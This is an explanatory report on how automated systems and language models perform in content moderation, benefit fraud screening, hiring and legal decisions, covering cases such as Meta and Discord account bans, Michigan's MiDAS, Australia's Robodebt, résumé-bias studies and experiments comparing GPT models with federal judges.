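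The researchers found that the tweets the classifiers got wrong were mostly swearing and insults that didn't target a protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech in order to discuss it. Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion, since the human annotators only moderately agreed with each other.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones scored in the top 3.2%, so a person reading that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22. That is slow work, but far better than one in 345 among all tweets. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using software to choose what people review, and they estimate that this would cost platforms far less than the maximum fines they face in Britain and Germany. With the staff numbers that X reported in 2023, though, their simulated system prevented only about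 a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to get similar results.

These results don't refute Meta's claims. Hate speech is one of the harder categories, and Meta's 13% is an average over many. Meta also trains its models on past decisions by its reviewers. Human moderation was not doing well either, as 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

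Models look better on standard test collections. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught more than 90% of unsafe items in each of four collections. The researchers found more errors when they scored the models on separate moderation criteria instead of one overall safe-or-unsafe label. On one criterion, nearly all the errors were false positives, which the researchers attributed to the models overreacting to surface features of the text.

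The evidence is less encouraging for languages with little text online. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the research, describes a test of models as judges of harmful text in 28 languages. The models struggled when the harm depended on context, as with subtle insults and bias. Meta's claim to cover the languages of 98% of people online therefore doesn't show that it judges posts in all those languages well.

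Few tests report error rates by social group. *Mod-Guide* (2026) cites earlier findings of bias by race, gender, religion and caste, and notes that little research has tested ways to reduce it when models moderate posts about minorities in languages other than English. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cinoo Lee and colleagues, which found that both people and software silence users who describe their own encounters with racism. Such posts often have to repeat the insult, so a system that reacts to the words will remove them.

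### Accounts that Meta deleted by mistake

In July 2026 the New York Times described several people who had lost their Meta accounts, and The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells some of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion for fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent in identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times contacted Meta.

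A Meta spokesman replied that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about, and repeated the 13% and 10% figures. If the older tools did ban them, these cases can't show how often language models make mistakes. Five cases selected by a newspaper couldn't give an error rate for the older tools either. But outsiders can't check the reply without Meta's records, and the older tools were evidently still disabling accounts in 2026.

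The Next Web says software also rejected Hanson's appeal, but Meta says people make the final decision on such appeals. She may have appealed before that policy took effect, since Meta announced it in the same month. In July, a member of the Oversight Board wrote that users with disabled accounts often can't appeal at all, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

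### Discord and the harmless grids

Between May and early July 2026, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images. Many of the images showed grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and screenshots of the item menu in Minecraft. Users blamed AI moderation, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records the case as a failure of an AI system.

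Discord's statement, quoted in GMX (2026), doesn't mention a language model. Discord said its systems flag content by "matching it against known harmful material", so this was an image-matching system. Exact matching misses cropped or resized copies, so platforms also look for close matches, typically by reducing each image to a short code that stays similar after small changes. Grids presumably had codes close to that of an image in Discord's collection, though Discord didn't explain why they matched.

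Discord expected some false matches, so its system was supposed to pause a user's uploads until staff had reviewed the image. A bug caused the system to ban the account instead. Staff still reviewed the images and correctly cleared the users, but the same bug stopped the system from lifting the bans.

Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) notes that 8,000 accounts is a tiny share of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. That makes the failure easy to miss in an overall error rate. Discord could have found it sooner by regularly checking whether accounts cleared by staff were still banned. The company admitted that it should have caught the problem earlier. It acted after about 200 more bans in a single weekend led to complaints online. It said it had restored every account, but a note that other users attached to its X post disputes this.

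### A wrong label of child exploitation

Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that one user banned over a Minecraft screenshot said the platform had accused them of posting child sexual abuse material.

When a platform wrongly removes a post, it can usually restore it, and the user has lost some readers and some time. A mistaken label of child exploitation also accuses the user of a serious crime. The platform is likely to close the whole account, including its messages, contacts and customers, and the user may be afraid to ask friends or colleagues for help because they would have to explain the accusation. Arise News quotes one wrongly accused user who said the experience had damaged his mental health. He got his account back only after journalists took up the case.

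Accusations can also be reported outside the platform. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Meta says it refers verified cases. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the center over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. If 1% were mistaken, that would be over 26,000 wrong reports. Restoring an account doesn't automatically withdraw a report.

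Missing real abuse material is also a very serious error, so a platform has good reason to block a suspicious image on weak evidence. But it can block the image at once and wait until a person has reviewed it before naming the offense or banning or reporting the user. Discord meant to do roughly this.

Even when a match is correct, the account's owner may not have posted the material. Hackers had taken over Athenia Rodney's accounts. If they posted the material, a reviewer who looked only at the images would have confirmed the violation and wrongly blamed her. Checking the account's login history might have cleared her.

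## How are models used to screen benefit claims and job applicants?

A bug at Discord banned users over flagged images before anyone had looked at them. Years earlier, public agencies had designed benefit systems that also acted on flags before a person had checked them, and that demanded money from the people flagged. Systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people. None of these systems used a language model, but agencies now buy newer tools for similar work, and some of the old mistakes could easily recur.

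### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. *Code and Consequences*, by the law professor Michele Gilman (2026), describes how it worked, relying largely on a federal appeals court ruling that in places repeats the claimants' own complaint. MiDAS searched up to six years of records for discrepancies. When it found one, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The agency didn't email, write or call, and people who had stopped claiming had no reason to log in. If they didn't answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud. The agency then stopped their benefits and demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. It collected by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

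Some of the discrepancies were false because MiDAS spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over all 13 weeks. Somebody who worked until mid-February and then honestly claimed benefits appeared to be hiding wages.

On one day in May 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued Lillian Scott six documents with four different case numbers. The one about fraud stated only that her actions indicated she had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. She protested in 2018, long after the appeal period had ended. In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the fraud notice was too vague for her to defend herself, and gave her 30 days to ask for a review, nine years after the accusation.

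Estimates of the number of people accused range from 20,000 to 50,000. The most complete count, in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 49,910 people from October 2013 to August 2015, some of whom had more than one case.

| Fraud cases | Number | Share that the state later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
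| Started by the computer, then passed to an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |
| Already resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Not part of the review |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). It is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, which means a positive predictive value of 7%. A federal court later described that 93% as false positives, but it is not a false positive rate.

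A reversal didn't always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. According to the state, most of these people had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS often detected real overpayments, but it treated all of them as deliberate, which was the basis for the heavy penalties. The state reversed a smaller share of the investigators' cases, though still nearly half, and those cases may have been different to begin with.

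The agency stopped letting a computer make findings alone in 2015, and in 2017 the legislature required a person to take part. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. It refunded over $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents and was then still looking for about 500 others, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement of a class action. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The class was this small because the state's Supreme Court had limited it to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

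### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia made the same averaging mistake with far more people. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government ran a scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security. According to the judge's summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the system divided a person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

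Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income for the year was A$26,000, which averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. They had correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the system calculated that they had failed to declare A$1,000 every fortnight. Unless they sent evidence to disprove this, the government treated the supposed overpayment as a debt.

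The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted during the lawsuit that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. The judge thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits don't have a steady income. Some people told the court they had considered suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand.

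The mismatch gave officials some reason to ask questions. They had calculated the debts of about 202,000 class action members from payslips, bank statements or similar information, and the judge thought these members' claims were weak. The debts were unlawful where the government had relied on the average alone.

Australia's prime minister apologized in 2020. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the rules in the Social Security Act, according to the financial regulator APRA's summary (2024). The government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Claimants who want an individual assessment will wait for their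 money until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Dutch system used a statistical risk score. Gilman writes that in 2013 the tax authorities adopted software to look for childcare benefit fraud, and that it associated low income and ethnic minority background with a higher risk. One input was whether a parent had a second nationality. The authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and made them repay benefits and pay fines, often thousands of euros. Parents couldn't find out what was missing from their applications, but had to prove their innocence anyway. Over 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised compensation, which has been slow to arrive.

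A language model might have avoided some of these errors. If a claimant's file contained an employer's letter giving the date a job ended, a model could have detected from it that averaging made no sense. But it couldn't have helped a Michigan claimant who never saw the questionnaire, because the agency treated a failure to respond as guilt.

### Michigan's new case reader

In March 2026, Michigan's health department told state senators that it had begun using an "AI case reading tool" for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food assistance scheme. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, as saying that staff can check only a small number of cases by hand. The tool lets the department scan every case before paying and picks out those most likely to contain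 a payment error. The department says eligibility staff still make every decision.

It isn't clear whether this tool uses a language model. The department said it uses Google's Vertex AI, which can run language models and other kinds of machine learning. The tool probably does include a language model, since it helps staff go through a case line by line. For several years the department has also used a separate program that copies figures from scanned payslips.

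Knezek described the target first as payment errors and then as "fraud". After MiDAS, Michigan has particular reason to distinguish between the two. A caseworker who thinks a discrepancy is likely a mistake will probably ask the family about it, while one who thinks it is likely fraud may start an investigation.

The department also has a financial reason to care more about wrongful approvals than wrongful rejections. Under a 2025 federal law, states must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, and the amount depends on their payment error rate. Wrongful rejections don't count toward that rate. Suppose a state has 1,000 doubtful applications, 800 of them from households that qualify. Approving them all would produce 200 errors that count toward the rate, while rejecting them all would produce 800 that don't.

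Nobody has shown that Michigan refuses more people for this reason, and the tool could help applicants, for example by catching an underpayment. But if the department judges the tool by the federal rate, it will learn nothing about eligible families who were turned away, and the tool could appear to improve only because staff had become stricter.

Federal accounting has a similar gap. According to *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Sterling Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, the law defines an improper payment as one that should not have been made or was for the wrong amount. When an agency wrongly refuses a family, it makes no payment, so the error isn't counted. Agencies must also count payments they can't confirm were proper because documents are missing. An official with an incomplete file therefore adds to the improper-payment total by paying, but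 not by refusing.

The US government publishes a separate error rate for refusals. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* when they say that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. The rate covers procedural errors as well as wrong decisions, so it doesn't mean that 44% of the refused families qualified.

### A controlled trial in Colorado

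Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, ran the most careful test of a language model in this field, working with Colorado's labor department on unemployment insurance. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the replies often decide the claim. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics to ask about and then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

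The tool used small language models. Claimants' records could not leave the state's secure computers, so the researchers took Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it on 46,000 examples based on questions that experienced adjudicators had written.

Eight adjudicators then worked on 200 old claims in which the employee had quit. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Everyone alternated between weeks with and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's work in both conditions. This produced 788 sets of questions. Six reviewers from the department compared sets for the same claim side by side, without knowing who or what had written them.

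The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is not distinguishable from zero. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with it (4.3 instead of 3.8), but the reviewers didn't prefer the results. Easy cases went a little faster, while in harder ones people spent the time they had saved correcting the draft.

All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool useful. The researchers also compared the model's unedited drafts with the questions the department had sent when the claims first came in. Reviewers preferred the model's drafts in 54% of 90 comparisons and the original questions in 31%. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without help in the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. An agency that looked only at user satisfaction and its old files would have missed this and concluded that the tool worked. The adjudicators in the trial may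 have been better than average, or may have taken more care because they had time and knew they were being studied.

One encouraging result came from two adjudicators who said the tool often pointed them to topics they would have missed. Their unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. That would matter to claimants, since their outcome shouldn't depend on who handles the file. But two people are too few to be confident in this result, and the researchers formed the group after the fact, from survey answers.

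The trial tested the quality of the questions but did not measure whether claimants got the right decision. The model was also weak by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model's output might need less editing. Agencies that must keep records on their own computers will usually be limited to open-weight models, though those have also improved a great deal.

### Britain's classifier and New Zealand's refusal

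Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained classifier, not a language model, to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan that covers living costs until the first regular payment arrives. The classifier scores each request for risk, and a member of staff reviews the highest-risk ones and makes the decision.

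*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the department's disclosure that, over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests for advances that the classifier had flagged. This saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per request. The department hasn't said what the classifier cost. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It estimates that annual fraud in advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, but credits most of the fall to other controls.

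The department's own fairness analysis found that the classifier was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, although staff were less likely to find anything wrong with their requests. The classifier also referred foreign nationals more often than British ones. Staff rejected the referred requests of both groups at the same rate, which could mean that the extra referrals were justified. But the staff presumably knew that the classifier had marked every request they saw as high-risk, so their decisions aren't an independent check on it. The department lacks the data to test for bias by race. It has promised to retrain the classifier.

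The 7,000 rejections also don't show how many honest people had to wait. The department would have to publish the total number of referrals to show that. Someone who asks for an advance usually needs the money soon, so the delay can hurt them even if the review ends in their favor.

In *Official Information Act request* (2026), a July reply to a member of the public, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development said that it doesn't use AI models or automated systems to detect benefit fraud and had no proposals or pilots to disclose. It also said it has no estimate of how much benefit fraud there is. Without that base rate, the ministry couldn't predict how many flags would be right if it ever bought a fraud-detection system.

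### Résumés with the names changed

Researchers usually test hiring software by giving it the same résumé under different names. If a model rates the résumé higher when the name suggests a white man, the candidate's qualifications can't explain the difference.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models that measure how closely two texts match, using over 500 résumés and over 500 job descriptions. The models favored white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%. These percentages show how often there was a statistically significant preference, but not its size, which could be small each time.

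Later experiments had models score résumés. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés. Women got slightly higher scores than similar men, and Black men got lower scores than similar white men. The researchers estimated that these gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. At three points, an employer screening 1,000 people from each group would hire about 30 fewer from the lower-scored group.

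Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the other direction. Prompts telling the models not to discriminate removed bias in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture and an instruction to be selective, the models consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

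Age has had less attention. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write résumés and then rate them. ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and rated older men highest.

These studies disagree even about which applicants lose out, so an employer can't apply a figure from one of them to its own software. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. An employer can cheaply run the same experiment on its own model, prompt and vacancies.

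### The Workday lawsuit

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched American lawsuit about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its recruitment software and been rejected almost every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

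In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software rejects applicants for them. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The case also provides little evidence about language models, since Mobley sued a few months after ChatGPT's release over rejections that came before it.

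### Scoring 1,200 applicants overnight

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University's summer research program for undergraduates used a language model to help screen about 3,000 applicants in 2026. Fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average and a minimum length for the personal statement, cut the pool to about 1,200. GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining statement on six criteria, such as initiative and how well the student had reflected on difficulties, for a maximum total of 18. It had to justify every score with quotations from the statement. Scoring the whole batch took less than five hours and cost $25.

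In earlier years, the program recruited and trained a team of graders, which took weeks. In 2026 a single coordinator went through the results in about four hours, starting with the highest scores. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the coordinator made every selection and that the model replaced only the graders.

Four hours for 1,200 applicants is 12 seconds each, which is too short to read a statement of 500 to 2,000 words. The researchers say that the quotations spared the coordinator from rereading whole statements. A coordinator can use a quotation to check a particular thing the student wrote, but not to find a good paragraph that the model left out. Someone looking for strong candidates from the top of a ranked list also has little reason to spend long at the bottom, so the model's score probably came close to deciding the outcome for low scorers.

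The low scores also varied the most between models. The researchers ran all the statements through two other OpenAI models as well. On average, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about two points for students who got 13 or more from GPT-5.2, and by four or more points for those who got less than 10. Some of this disagreement arose because GPT-4o was too lenient with weak statements and because GPT-5-mini was, in the researchers' view, inadequate for the task. Even so, a student's rank near the bottom depended heavily on the choice of model.

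The researchers adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's on about nine examples. They acknowledge that they didn't formally compare the model with human graders on other statements or check whether it treated groups of students differently. They also point out that human graders get tired and disagree with each other. An experiment to find out whether the model or human graders do better would not have been expensive, because the researchers could have compared the model's scores with those the old graders gave in a previous year.

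### Refusals that nobody sees

MiDAS became a scandal because its victims knew that something had happened to them. The state accused them of fraud and took their wages, so they phoned legal aid offices, hired lawyers and talked to reporters. An eligible family that gets a letter refusing food assistance may conclude that it doesn't qualify, and a job applicant may hear nothing.

People who are refused also seldom learn whether software was involved. Michigan tells SNAP applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", which wouldn't suggest to most people that an AI tool reads their file. Mobley had to guess that software was involved from the number and timing of his rejections. A right to an explanation would help only if people knew that software might have played a part.

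A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system works. Even in Michigan, where large sums were at stake, claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings, and the state later reversed about 70% of the rest. Many of those people hadn't received a proper notice. Refused applicants have less reason to appeal, since nobody is demanding money from them.

Institutions also can't see these errors in their own results. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them would do it well. The software picks 100 for interview, and 90 of those are good, so its positive predictive value is 90% and the employer is pleased. But the software has rejected the other 110 good candidates, so its sensitivity is only 45%. The employer never sees them work, so its records never show the mistake. If it trains the next version of the software on the people it hired, that version can't learn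 from the good candidates the first one rejected.

Checking a random sample of refusals is the way to find mistaken ones. At Purdue, staff could mix 100 low-scoring statements with some high-scoring ones and have people grade them without seeing the model's scores. Grading the low-scoring ones would take about eight hours at five minutes each. Benefit agencies could copy the quarterly reviews in which federal and state teams already check a random selection of unemployment decisions. For refusals, though, rereading the file isn't always enough. If an agency refused someone over a missing payslip, a reviewer with the same file will reach the same answer, so somebody also has to contact the claimant and ask for the payslip.

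## Do people decide such cases better than models?

The caseworkers, moderators and lecturers who would otherwise make these decisions get tired, work fast and disagree with each other. A model's mistakes are a reason not to use it only if these people make fewer mistakes, or less harmful ones. Few institutions measure how often their staff are wrong, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

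### Judges and GPT-4o on the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The defendant, a senior officer, had supplied forces that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed this help specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that didn't require such proof, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's behavior, which shouldn't affect the legal question. He either regretted the violence and joined a reconciliation commission or publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

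Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. They also compared the results with those of law students who had done the same exercise. These are the approximate shares that upheld the conviction:

| | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supported reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
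| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant than on the sympathetic one, while GPT-4o treated both about the same. The judges also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent counted against it, though with so few judges this could be chance. GPT-4o upheld fewer convictions when the precedent counted against them, but it still upheld about three-quarters of those. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans toward upholding because most real appeals fail.

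Three of the 31 judges, who had only an hour, reached a decision that contradicted their own written reasons. GPT-4o never did this in 100 runs. However, 24 of its 100 decisions changed when the researchers later repeated the runs with the same settings.

### GPT-5's perfect score

The second experiment, which Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges, used a more ordinary case. A driver had badly injured a passenger, and the court valued the passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states and both people lived in the other, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. A court in Wyoming had to follow a clear rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to apply a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"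 to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%. Only GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, at 50%, did worse than the judges. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones should do at least as well.

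The judges' 52% accuracy makes them look more careless than they were. Under the Wyoming rule, 10 of 13 judges were right, compared with 22 of 48 under the South Dakota standard. Of the 29 judges who erred, 26 were applying the standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer, since the place of the injury is one of the factors it lists. Still, 14 of those 26 gave a plainly mistaken reason. They relied on where the driver lived at the time of the lawsuit, but the legally relevant time is that of the accident.

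### Exams, posts and bail

People also make mistakes in more routine work. Graders get tired, and the mark they give one exam can influence the next. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a study in which a model regraded exams from four law courses. Its grades correlated highly with the professors', sometimes almost as highly as a professor's own grades do when they mark the same exams twice. A high correlation means that the two rank students similarly, but their marks can still differ, since a model that took ten points off every student's grade would correlate perfectly. GPT-4o's generous marking of the failed Polish judgments shows that models and human graders don't always agree.

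Content moderators typically spend 10 to 30 seconds on a post. OpenAI found that GPT-4 labeled content about as accurately as moderators with light training, though well-trained experts were more accurate than both. Meta says its newer models make fewer mistakes than its staff. Michigan reversed many decisions in MiDAS fraud cases that human investigators had handled.

The bail study that Posner and Saran discuss, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), used a statistical model, not a language model. New York judges are supposed to grant bail according to the risk that a defendant won't return to court. The model predicted that risk better than judges who had the same information. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using it could cut jailing by about 42% without any increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered the seriousness of the alleged crime, which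 New York law did not allow.

### Can people spot AI-written text?

Most people can barely tell AI writing from human writing, which matters if a university gives up its detector and relies on its lecturers' judgment instead. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

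*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on how well people recognize AI-generated text, images and voices, and found that accuracy was mostly close to chance. In one study, 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. They wrongly attributed the other 36% of human texts to AI, so a lecturer's suspicion multiplied the odds of AI authorship by only about 1.6. In another, medical school admissions readers were right 56% of the time. Two people who assess applications to a physical therapy program did far better, at 97% and 99%. Many of the studies had only a handful of raters, so a result "no better than chance" can also mean that the study was too small to detect a modest ability.

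Experience with chatbots seems to explain much of the difference in how well people detect AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge whether 300 English articles, half of them AI-written, were written by a human or by AI. In the first batch of 60, four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly marked about half of the human ones as AI, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% and wrongly marked about 4%. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

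Each of the five readers was less reliable alone. One caught none of the articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written to sound human, and another wrongly marked 30% of the human articles in one batch as AI-written. A university will rarely have five such readers for an essay, and it can't assume that a confident lecturer has their skill.

Models have since become very good at recognizing AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written each text. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. In a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and mistook one of 9,687 English texts by people for AI writing. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay was a useless test in 2023, but with a current model and a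 well-written prompt it works about as well as the best commercial detector.

### Settled law and disputed facts

These results are strong evidence for models, but on a narrower question than most institutions face. In both judge experiments, the facts were already settled. The war-crimes file included a statement of agreed facts, and the accident file contained an earlier judge's findings. Only the question of law remained, and the researchers had decided in advance which answer was correct.

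In a fraud or cheating case, people usually disagree about what happened. Suppose an unemployment claimant didn't report two weeks' wages. A model can apply the earnings limit and calculate the overpayment correctly, but deciding whether she hid the money on purpose requires judging whether her explanation is believable, and there is no known correct answer to check that judgment against. So nobody can say how often models or caseworkers decide such cases correctly.

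Researchers can test judgments of fact when they can find out the truth some other way. They know who wrote the texts in a test collection, and court records show which released defendants failed to appear, though not what the jailed ones would have done. An agency could test a model and its caseworkers on claims that investigators later resolved through bank records, as long as it removed those records from the files they saw.

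### The same mistake for everyone

GPT-4.1 and the judges got about the same share of the accident cases right, but GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived. If Wyoming's courts had relied on it, everyone in that situation would have had the wrong law applied to their case, whereas human judges would have applied the right law to most of them.

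Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply for a benefit and 100 are wrongly refused. If caseworkers make such mistakes at random and all 100 apply again to a different caseworker, about 10 will be wrongly refused a second time. If a model refuses them because it misreads an unusual type of payslip, all 100 will be refused again in every office that uses the model.

Uniform mistakes are easier to fix once somebody finds them. Correcting how the model reads that payslip would help all 100 people at once, whereas an agency can't retrain hundreds of caseworkers so quickly. Human errors aren't entirely random either, since 14 judges made the same mistake about the driver's home, and people in the same office can share habits and prejudices.

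### When departing from the rule is right

A strict decision isn't always the best one. In the accident experiment, 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, but 46% would have if they had all followed the law. The gap could be due to chance, but the judges may well have thought it unfair to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. GPT-5, working from the same materials as the judges, applied the cap whenever the law required.

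On the other hand, judges can use discretion badly without admitting it. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a defendant who lost because of a bad impression would have had nothing to appeal against. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student, and few people would want students as judges. But this assumes that experience improved the judges' decisions in this case, which is the point in dispute. Experience may also teach judges to reach the result they prefer and then write conventional reasons for it.

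An institution that wants some leniency could write it into the instructions, for example by telling the model to accept late evidence after a bereavement. Posner and Saran tried something similar with GPT-4o, telling it to adopt various judicial philosophies, including one on which judges should consider the practical consequences of a ruling. When precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, it still upheld the conviction every time. Newer models may be easier to steer, but an institution should test this before relying on it.

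### Accuracy or legitimacy?

Tao Huang argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy. Platforms have great power over what people can say, but nobody elected them, so they need users to accept their decisions as legitimate. In an easy case, where the answer is clear, legitimacy requires a correct, fast and transparent decision. In a hard case, the facts may be complicated, the rule may be vague, or two rules may conflict. Reasonable people might disagree, for example, about whether a ban on child nudity should have an exception for a newsworthy photograph. Huang points out that US Supreme Court justices disagreed in 26 of the 43 free speech cases they decided over 20 years.

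Huang concludes that accuracy can't be measured in hard cases because they have no agreed answer, so users need a well-reasoned justification and a chance to take part. In Huang's view, human experts should decide these cases, while language models identify them, gather context and help to explain decisions. Huang doubted that language models were worth their cost and delay even for easy cases, but Meta has since moved much of its review to them.

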